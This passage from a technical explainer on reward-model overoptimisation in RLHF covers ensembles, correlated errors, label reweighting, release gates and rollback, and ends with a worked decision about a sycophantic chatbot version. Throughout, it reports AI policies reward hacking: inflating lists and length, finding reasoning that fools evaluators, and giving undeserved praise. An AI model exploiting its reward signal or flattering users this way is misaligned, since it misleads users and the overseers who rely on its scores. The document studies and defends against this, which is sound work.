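Overoptimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the penalty reduced it, but prevented it only when combined with a small KL penalty (a multiplier of 0.01). A single reward model needed a multiplier of 0.2, which limited the policy's improvement.

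The labels in that experiment contained random mistakes but no human biases. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the *pretraining seed*, which sets a model's initial values and the sample of text it learns from. They then fine-tuned each version five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

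The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data like their training data, so an ordinary accuracy test would have given a company no reason to prefer one over another. But they diverged on new responses. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time.

Reward models with the same pretraining shared more errors, so ensembles of models with different pretraining did better. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model compared the chosen summaries with those of the starting policy. Summaries chosen by the mean score of five reward models with different pretraining won 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning seed and an average of 85.3% for single reward models.

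Even the more varied ensembles shared serious errors. In a dialogue task, about 8% of the responses in the training data were lists, and lists were no more common among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. After training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the policy's responses were lists. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers.

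Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the reward models in an ensemble disagree about borderline cases but may extrapolate in the same way to responses far from their training data. A policy that moves far enough from that data can then produce responses that every model overrates.

In their experiments, the larger reward model, which had been trained on these comparisons, detected less reward hacking than PaLM 2, a language model that had not. A company that evaluates an ensemble with another reward model trained on the same labels is therefore likely to overestimate how well the ensemble works.

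Experiments conflict on the best rule for combining scores. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was usually at or near the top and that the minimum did worse. Hahami and colleagues attribute such results to ensembles that are small or have closely correlated members, because the minimum discards every score but the lowest. The minimum also lets one member's low score override the others, so if one member underrates clarifying questions, the policy will ask fewer of them even if the other four score them correctly.

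### What variety costs

With five reward models, each response gets five scores, so the Meta training run that needed about five million scores with one model would need about 25 million.

| How the members differ | Extra training for five members | Scoring cost | Can reveal disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Four more fine-tuning runs | Five times | Yes |
| Pretraining seed | Four more pretraining and fine-tuning runs | Five times | Yes, more of it |
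| Training data | Four more fine-tuning runs, and more labels or weaker members | Five times | Yes |
| Design or original developer | Four more fine-tuning runs on other models | Depends on their sizes | Yes |
| Separate scoring layers on one shared model | Little | Slightly more than one model | Yes |
| Averaged weights | Four more fine-tuning runs | One model | No |

Few companies could afford to pretrain five large language models just to score responses. Splitting the training data among the reward models is cheaper, but Coste and colleagues gave every model all the data because training on less would make each one less accurate. Using data from different rounds could also add variety, although Wolf and colleagues gained little by combining small reward models from successive rounds.

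Using several reward models takes less computation if they share most of their network. A reward model has a large network that processes the text and a small final layer that turns the result into a score. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) describes putting three final layers on one shared network with 1.3 billion parameters. Policies trained on its scores reached about the same gold reward as those trained on three separate models, and the shared model needed one pass through the training data instead of three.

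Another design gives each member an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights added to the shared network. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reports that training only the adapters worked poorly because the shared network had never learned to predict rewards. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) reports that adapter-based members were too similar for their disagreement to be informative, so its training method includes a term that makes them differ more.

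*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to make a single one. This works because models fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to stay similar enough to be combined this way. Scoring then takes no more compute than with one reward model. But the averaged model produces only one score, so it can't show where the original models disagree. The original models also can't have different pretraining, because they need a common starting point.

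In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) build the variety into one model during training. They copy some of its layers into eight "experts", train them, and merge them back into an ordinary reward model. In tests with a small model, this generally led to a higher gold reward than ensembles of four models or averaged weights, though the gold reward still declined after its peak. The reward models in these tests were weak. The ordinary one picked the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, worse than guessing, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better reward models.

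A single reward model can also estimate its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as too computationally demanding for training large models on fresh responses, and proposes a reward model that outputs a calibrated range with each score. This kind of calibration normally assumes that new responses resemble the ones used to set the ranges, which becomes less true as training changes the policy's responses.

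### Why extra members soon stop helping

Suppose each member's score is the true quality plus an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation c. The variance of the mean's error is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

(n × s² + n(n − 1) × c × s²) / n² = s²(c + (1 − c)/n).

Increasing n, the number of reward models in the ensemble, shrinks (1 − c)/n but doesn't change c, the correlation between their errors. If c is 0.6, the average of five models has 68% of the error variance of a single model, and adding more models can't bring it below 60%.

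| Correlation between errors | 3 members | 5 members | 10 members | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.39 | 59% | 51% | 45% | 39% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 68% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 92% | 91% | 90% |

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven developers on 1,000 questions, each answered by 100 people, about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Any five of them were worth about 2.0. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel.

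Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, found that four open reward models, built on three kinds of language model, were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.55 between their errors. The true correlation may be lower, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake in that reference model looks like an error that all four share.

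An ensemble reduces scoring error more than it improves the chosen responses. In the earlier example of choosing the best of 16 responses, with equal spreads of quality and error, the winner had a true quality of 1.25 and an error of 1.25. An ensemble of five models whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 would cut the error to 0.93 but raise the quality only to 1.36. Perfect scores would raise it to 1.77. Afrin and Shihab found a similar pattern when choosing from 32 responses. For one of their policies, going from one model to four reduced the average overestimate from 1.19 to 0.80, but the gap between the chosen response and the best available one shrank only from 1.80 to 1.62.

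They also compared several ways of combining five members' scores on maths problems, and none clearly beat the plain mean at selecting correct answers. The test could have missed a modest difference, because it had only 120 problems and only 3% of the policy's attempts were correct.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about the policy in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They treat each member as a random draw from the reward models that one training process could produce. As members are added, the true quality of a policy trained on their mean score approaches that of a policy trained on the process's average reward model. With n members, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many members. If the process's reward models favour confident answers on average, the policy converges on that bias.

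The theorem doesn't help in practice with choosing how many reward models to use, because the worst-case constant in the underlying bound can be very large. It is about 10²⁷ when scores range from −3 to 3 and the KL multiplier is 0.1.

### Why agreement is not proof of accuracy

Each member's error can be split into a part that all members share and a part of its own. Disagreement depends on the differences between members' scores, and the shared part cancels out of those differences. On average, the variance among the members' scores is

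s²(1 − c)(n − 1)/n.

Suppose five reward models each have error variance s², and their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.6. Their expected disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores, is 0.32s², and the variance of their mean's error is 0.68s². If the correlation rises to 0.9 and s² stays the same, disagreement falls to 0.08s² but the variance of the mean's error rises to 0.92s². A team tracking only disagreement would see it fall by three-quarters and might conclude that the reward had become more reliable.

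Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error without further assumptions. The answer that blames the oven has an average score of 2.6. Its true quality could be 2.6 with no shared error, or 1.0 with a shared error of 1.6. The members' scores would be the same in both cases, so the company needs outside evidence, such as a baker's judgment.

In Kohli's test, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 90.9% of those answers were right. If the models' errors had been independent, 99.99% of those answers would have been right.

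Training can make agreement between evaluators even less reliable. The four evaluators that failed to prevent the collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's maths experiment were the model in training and fixed models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The researchers averaged the logarithms of the evaluators' probabilities that an answer was correct, so one low probability reduced the result more than it would if they had averaged the probabilities themselves. If three evaluators gave 99% and one gave 1%, the combined value would be 31% instead of about 75%.

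The crowd of evaluators made the reward smoother, but late in training the policy still found stock forms of reasoning that led most of them to rate wrong answers as correct. The evaluators came from different developers, but their errors weren't independent enough to prevent this. The experiment didn't test using the lowest score as the reward, which would have let one low score block a response.

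### Disagreement as an alarm

A rise in disagreement is still a useful warning. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the ensemble's mean score, the variance among the members' scores almost tripled. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models ranked responses less consistently as training went on. In both cases, the policy had begun to write responses that the labels barely covered. The diverging win rates for version 12 of Meta's characters were a similar signal.

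Penalising disagreement between reward models makes it less useful for detecting errors. With noisy labels, the variance in the models' scores rose by only about 20% when Coste and colleagues penalised it, compared with about 150% when they optimised the mean score alone. The policy had learned to avoid responses the models disagreed on, but it could still produce responses that all of them overrated.

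A company can detect reward model errors more reliably if it keeps some reward models out of policy training. Eisenstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that used two reward models trained on separate halves of the data, one to train the policy and the other to measure the results. The gap between their scores grew as the policy moved away from its starting point. Because both models had the same pretraining, the gap probably understated their errors.

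One measure is the share of response pairs on which five reward models split three to two. It needs no human labels, so a team can use 10,000 pairs per round. If the normal share is 20%, the margin of error is less than one percentage point, and even a rise to 22% would stand out. The team has to use the same models in both rounds, because retraining them could change the share. To check whether new topics caused a rise, the team can also have the old policy answer the new prompts. If the models split just as often on those responses, the new topics are probably the cause.

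### Sending disagreements to people

In Kohli's results, the panel's majority vote was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 questions. It was wrong 37% of the time when the models disagreed, compared with 9% when they were unanimous. If people had reviewed all 681 questions on which the models disagreed, they would have caught about 251 of the errors. They would have missed the other 29, where all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

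Disagreement between reward models has been less successful as a way to choose which comparisons to label for training. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, in which labelling the comparisons an ensemble disagreed on worked no better than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving attributed this partly to the similarity of the ensemble's models, which all came from the same language model.

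A company should therefore also review cases where the members agree. Suppose it can collect 400 judgments a round in addition to its random audit. It might use 200 on pairs that split the members and 200 on pairs where every member strongly favours the same response, sampled at random and judged blind as in the audit. If people often reject the response that every member favours, the members share an error, and the company needs new labels more than new members.

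### When an ensemble is worth its cost

The audit can show whether an ensemble is likely to help. For each audited pair, the team records which members chose the response that people preferred, then measures how often members are wrong on the same pairs. The team should also use a separate set of pairs to check whether the ensemble chooses correctly more often than its best member.

Errors by the human raters make the reward models' errors look more correlated than they are. For responses rated on a numerical scale, Afrin and Shihab offer a correction that uses two independent ratings of each response. The team measures one model's errors against the first rating and another model's against the second, then calculates how the two sets of errors vary together. The raters' errors cancel out on average if they are unrelated to each other and to the models' errors.

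If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.6, doubling an ensemble from five members to ten lowers the error variance from 68% to 64% of a single reward model's. If new labels instead halved the shared part of that variance, five members would lower the total to 38%. Ensembles are therefore most useful when labels are noisy, scoring takes little compute and the members make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues found a noticeable gain from a fourth member but usually little from a fifth. Their ensembles also helped when each member was about as large as the policy, so using a larger reward model doesn't necessarily remove the benefit.

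If scoring every response with five reward models takes too much compute, a company can train the policy on one reward model, or on an averaged one, and use the five separate models only for monitoring. In a run with five million responses, having all five score a random 1% would add 250,000 scores, or 5% more scoring compute if the models are the same size.

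## Deciding when to slow, retrain or roll back

If an audit shows that the reward model has become unreliable, or an ensemble flags responses it can't score, the company has to decide whether to release the new policy and, if not, what to repair.

### The order of the gates

A *gate* is a check that a new version must pass before it goes further. Gates that use few resources and don't expose users to the new version come first.

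| Gate | What it tests | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Blind audit | Whether people agree with the reward model, and whether they prefer the new policy | Rare faults, and mistakes the judges share |
| Behaviour counts | How often known habits occur, such as farewells or refusals | Habits nobody thought to count |
| Independent tests | Skills and risks that the reward model had no part in scoring | Anything outside the tests |
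| Small live trial | How users respond to the new version | Slow harms, and faults that users enjoy |
| Staged release | Rare faults, on a growing share of traffic | Slow harms, if the stages are short |

The audit has two parts. The first checks the reward model before training, which avoids wasting a training run on one that fails. In the second, after training, people compare the new policy's responses with the current policy's.

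Independent tests can reveal losses that the reward model doesn't measure. Annotators and the reward model both preferred version 7 of Meta's characters to the version before it. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a maths benchmark and 66.6% on short programming tasks, while the Llama model it came from scored 68.0% and 86.0%. Nie and colleagues accepted these losses because people use the characters for conversation, but a company selling a coding assistant should stop training if it finds similar losses.

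Meta typically gives 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one in its week-long live trials. A staged release then raises the new version's share in steps, pausing at each. If OpenAI had paused the GPT-4o update at 10% of users for a few days, far fewer people would have used the sycophantic version, though complaints might have taken longer to build up.

The company also has to decide who can stop a release. At Meta, a new version needs to pass automated safety tests and a review by a red team, whose members try to provoke harmful behaviour. OpenAI has promised that concerns about a model's behaviour can block a launch.

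The power to stop a release should belong to someone whose targets don't depend on engagement. An expert tester's objection could pause the release while people audit the behaviour. Anyone who overrides the objection should have to record why.

### Setting limits before seeing results

A team that chooses its measure of success after a trial can nearly always find one that looks encouraging. If it has five independent measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, a useless update will appear to improve at least one of them about 23% of the time.

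Spotify avoids this with a rule fixed in advance, described by Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*. It recommends releasing a change only if all four conditions hold:

- At least one success measure has clearly improved.
- Every *guardrail*, a measure the change must not harm, is shown to be no worse than an agreed margin.
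- No measure has clearly declined.
- The experiment itself passes its quality checks, such as whether the two groups have the expected sizes.

Under this rule, a gain in one measure can't compensate for harm in another. The guardrail condition also prevents a small trial from passing just because it has too little data to detect harm. For example, if the agreed margin is a two-point fall in helpfulness, an estimated fall of 0.5 points passes with a margin of error of 1 point but fails with a margin of error of 3, because the true fall could then be 3.5 points.

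### Twenty checks every round

Suppose a team runs 20 checks a round, each with a 5% chance of failing when nothing is wrong. Twenty is realistic, since Nie and colleagues tracked twelve characteristics of responses and, before launch, nine public benchmarks. If the checks are independent, a harmless update has a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of passing all 20, so it sets off at least one alarm 64% of the time. The team can expect an average of one false alarm a round. If the checks are correlated, the alarms will cluster in fewer rounds, but the average stays the same.

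The team could divide the 5% among the checks, so that each has a 0.25% chance of failing by accident. This cuts the chance of any false alarm in a round to about 5%, but makes each check less sensitive. A check that used to detect a certain fault 80% of the time would detect it only about 37% of the time.

Repeating each failed check on a new sample works better. A harmless update fails a given check 5% of the time but fails it twice in a row only 0.25% of the time. An update with the real fault fails it 80% of the time and twice in a row 64% of the time. When nothing is wrong, repeating failed checks adds an average of one check a round. If a check for a severe harm fails, the team should stop the release before repeating the check.

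Guardrails have the opposite problem, because a good update has to pass all of them. If a harmless update has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). To release a good update 80% of the time with ten guardrails and one success measure, Schultzberg and colleagues' correction requires the update to have about a 98% chance of passing each test. For a guardrail tested at the 5% level, that takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as an 80% chance. A company should therefore let only a few measures block a release and investigate when an update fails on the others.

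### Changing the reward or the labels

Correcting the reward code is usually the easiest repair, but it works only if the team can state the fault as a rule. Jackson and colleagues could state one for broken tool calls. Meta's characters sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit, so Nie and colleagues added a penalty for long responses, among other changes, and these loops fell by 57.8% in live traffic.

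Lowering the weight of a suspect reward requires another training run and may reduce the benefit more than the fault. In Meta's heart experiment, the policy trained with a weight of 0.1 kept only 35% of the extra hearts gained at 0.3, but 62% of the extra farewells. However, it avoided most of the loss in helpfulness.

Fresh labels correct the reward model itself. At Meta, adding December's labels raised accuracy on that month's static comparisons from about 62% to 74%.

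The number of labels needed depends on how a company collects them. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with a larger model standing in for human judges. They updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the judge compared the two whose ranking was most uncertain according to an ensemble of 100 small scoring layers. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. If each comparison took a person three minutes, labeling would take about 1,000 hours instead of 10,000.

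This is more encouraging than Gleave and Irving's finding that choosing comparisons by disagreement was no better than choosing them at random. But the judge was simulated and its standards never changed, so the saving with real people could be much smaller.

### Reweighting old labels

Even unlimited old data doesn't produce the right reward model for a new policy, so a company waiting for fresh labels can reweight its old ones, as Ackermann and colleagues do.

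Suppose one in a thousand of the old policy's answers listed ten or more causes. A billion comparisons would include about two million with such a list, so the reward model would have plenty of examples. But training minimises the average penalty over all comparisons, and those with long lists make up only 0.2% of the total. If the reward model can't fit short and long lists equally well, it will fit the short ones better. Once the new policy mostly writes long lists, most of the answers the reward model scores will be the kind it fits less well.

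In symbols, let θ_old be the reward model settings with the lowest average penalty L on the old policy's responses, and θ_new the best settings for the new policy's. By definition,

L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

More old data brings the reward model closer to θ_old, which doesn't close this gap.

Ackermann and colleagues multiply each old comparison's penalty by an *importance weight*:

w = [p_new(A) × p_new(B)] / [p_old(A) × p_old(B)].

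Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the new and old policies give to each response. The weight makes each old comparison count in proportion to how often the new policy would produce it. The full ratio would also include the probabilities of the prompt and the person's choice, but these cancel if they haven't changed. In a live product, the method therefore corrects for new kinds of response but not for new topics or changed tastes.

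Suppose the old policy's answers were 50% short, 40% medium and 10% long, and the new policy's are 10%, 30% and 60%. A comparison of two long answers gets a weight of 6 × 6 = 36, and one of two short answers gets 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Of 1,000 old comparisons, about ten would pair two long answers and carry 36% of the total weight, so a few careless choices among them could change the reward model. By a standard measure, the weighted set would contain as much information as about 68 equally weighted comparisons.

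Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the reward model's error is proportional to the largest weight and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If the largest weight is ten times as high, the same guarantee therefore needs 100 times as many comparisons. Real weights can be far larger than 36, because a response's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

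To keep training stable, the method raises each weight to a small power, η. An η of 1 leaves the weights unchanged, and 0 makes them all equal. The language-model experiments mainly used 0.001, so a comparison that should count a million times as much as another counts only 1.4% more.

They trained policies in three stages, reweighting the comparisons and retraining the reward model before each new stage. The table shows how often a separate gold reward model preferred the policy's response to a reference answer:

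| Task and policy | Ordinary training | Full method |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The gains were large for summaries and small for chat. Only the first row averages several runs. The method also raised the win rate on summaries from 57.0% to 70.4% when GPT-4.1 nano supplied both the labels and the final judgments.

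The weights may explain only a small part of these gains. At each new stage, the method also measures KL divergence from the latest policy instead of the original. In a single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, changing only the KL reference reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so the new reference accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement. Retraining the reward model might also help without any weights, by replacing some of its random errors with different ones, but the experiments didn't test this. Raising η from 0.001 to 0.03 had no consistent effect.

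The full method took 19% more computing time than ordinary training. It also needs the old policy's probability for every labelled response, so a company should record those probabilities or keep the old policy. Because the KL reference moves, the company should also track how far the policy has moved from its original version.

For comparison, Ackermann and colleagues tested a method that automatically labels new responses, preferring the kind of answer the policy gives most often. When the smallest policy was used for summaries, this method won 57.1% of comparisons, a lower share than ordinary training did.

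### Adapting to unlabelled responses

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) proposes DIAL, a method that combines old labels with unlabelled new responses. The reward model turns each conversation into a numerical representation before scoring it. A second component, the *critic*, uses these representations to learn to tell old conversations from new ones. Training then adjusts the representations to make the two groups harder to tell apart, while keeping the scores consistent with the old labels. If this works, what the reward model learned from old responses also applies to new ones.

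DIAL was tested during policy training on requests that sound harmful, some of which the policy should answer and some of which it should refuse. After each pass through the training data, the reward model was adapted to a new sample of the policy's responses. The policy improved faster than with a fixed reward model and did better on held-out requests. The test had clear right answers, so it provides little evidence about ordinary chat.

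DIAL doesn't need the old policy's probabilities, and it can adapt to new prompts as well as new responses. But matching the two groups can hide differences that people care about. If the reward model learns to represent lists of fifteen causes the same way as lists of five, it will give the long lists the high scores it gave the short ones. Wu and Choudhury warn of similar shortcuts and say that training against a critic can be unstable.

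New labels are much more valuable when the new material is very different from the reward model's training data. In one test, a reward model trained on short fragments of student essays then graded whole essays. Its scores had a correlation of 0.52 with human grades. DIAL raised this to 0.58, while training on labelled whole essays gave 0.86. A company can use reweighting or DIAL while people produce fresh labels, but neither method can show whether people like what the new policy does.

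### Restarting and rolling back

Restarting training from an earlier policy requires a full training run and discards improvements along with unwanted behaviour. It makes most sense when a fault persists after the reward model is retrained, as happened in the loops in which Wolf and colleagues continued training from an overoptimised policy.

Rolling back, which means replacing the live version with an earlier one, protects users fastest but needs preparation. A company should store each policy with the reward model, weights, thresholds and score scaling that produced it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* recommends keeping versions of all these settings because together they define the reward. OpenAI's rollback took about 24 hours because the company moved traffic gradually to keep the service stable.

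A rollback doesn't fix what made the policy worse. Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods of continuous training improved the policy for a while and then made it collapse. Going back to a version saved before the collapse did work, but adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented the collapse and produced a better policy. Conversations with the bad version also stay in the logs after a rollback, so the company has to keep them out of the examples that later policies imitate.

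### How fast to run the loop

Short rounds keep the training data close to the current policy. Jackson and colleagues argue that older data would make training harder and increase the risk of overoptimisation. Asghari and colleagues report that retraining more often improves results, though starting from scratch each time becomes expensive.

A fast loop leaves little time for slow harms to appear. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If each round takes five hours, as at Cursor, a harm that takes a week to show will appear about 33 releases later, and the team will struggle to tell which release caused it. Human audits can't keep up either, since 400 judgments a round would mean 1,920 a day.

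Small declines can also pass every comparison with the previous version. If each release makes answers 0.1% worse, no practical test will detect the decline, but after 34 releases they are 3.3% worse. The company should therefore compare the current version with the one from a week or a month earlier. It can also keep a small, randomly chosen group of users on an older version for several months.

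How quickly a company should release new versions depends on how soon users can judge the results. Composer's users currently respond within about an hour of a suggested edit. As agents take on longer tasks, Jackson and colleagues expect people to check in only every few hours, and by then a five-hour training loop may already have replaced the version that did the work. For advice about health or relationships, the consequences may take months to appear. A company can still train quickly on such conversations, but it should release new versions more slowly.

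### From alarm to action

| Alarm | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary check fails | Chance | Repeat it on a new sample |
| Audit accuracy falls, even on the old policy's answers to new prompts | New topics | Label recent prompts and retrain the reward model |
| Audit accuracy falls only on the new policy's answers | The policy has moved beyond the labels | Make smaller updates, collect fresh labels, and reweight old ones meanwhile |
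| The reward rises while independent tests get worse | Overoptimisation | Use an earlier version from the same training run |
| A habit spreads and one reward favours it | A biased reward | Lower that reward's weight or correct its labels |
| Invalid outputs increase on hard tasks | Reward code that ignores failures | Count them as failures |
| A habit returns after the reward model is corrected | Training examples or the starting policy | Filter the examples and restart |
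| Users like the version but expert testers object | A fault that users enjoy | Pause the release and audit that behaviour |
| Serious harm appears after release | Not yet known | Roll back, then investigate |

### One release decision

Suppose a company has a new version of its chatbot, trained partly on thumbs-up predictions. It set these limits before training began:

| Measure | Limit | Result |
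|---|---|---|
| Reward model accuracy, 400 audited pairs | At least 67.6% | 71% |
| People's preference for the new version, 1,000 blind pairs | Lower bound above 47% | 53% ± 3.1 |
| Factual accuracy | Fall of no more than 1.5 points | +0.2 ± 1.0 |
| Days active, one-week trial | Clear increase | +1.2% ± 0.5 |
| Thumbs-up, one-week trial | Clear increase | +6% ± 2 |
| Undeserved praise, one-week trial | No clear increase | From 4.0% to 6.8% |

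For the last measure, reviewers read conversations in which users had shared their own work, 1,000 from each version, without knowing which version had written the replies. The increase was 2.8 points, give or take 2.0. A second sample of the same size showed a rise from 4.2% to 6.6%, so the increase is unlikely to be due to chance.

The earlier behaviour count had found no clear increase in praise, but it used stored conversations in which the current version had written the previous turns. In the live trial, the history contained the new version's own praise, which it may have imitated.

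The company follows its rule and doesn't release the version, even though it passed five of six checks and users came back more often. They may have come back because of the undeserved praise, so the extra activity can't show that the praise is harmless. If users share their work in two million conversations a week, the average increase of 2.6 percentage points would mean 52,000 more conversations a week with undeserved praise.

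To find the cause, the team takes 500 pairs of responses that differ mainly in how much they praise the user. Reviewers who have read the work prefer the plainer response in 70% of pairs. The main reward model's scores match the reviewers' choices on most pairs, but the thumbs-up model scores the response with more praise higher in 75%. The team cuts the thumbs-up weight from 0.3 to 0.1 and retrains from the version now in use. It also commissions 2,000 new comparisons about praise, which take about 100 hours at three minutes each.

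If the next version still praises too much, the team will remove the thumbs-up reward. Meanwhile, the trial users will return to the current version. People will label some of the trial conversations for the reward model, but the team won't train the policy to imitate any of them.
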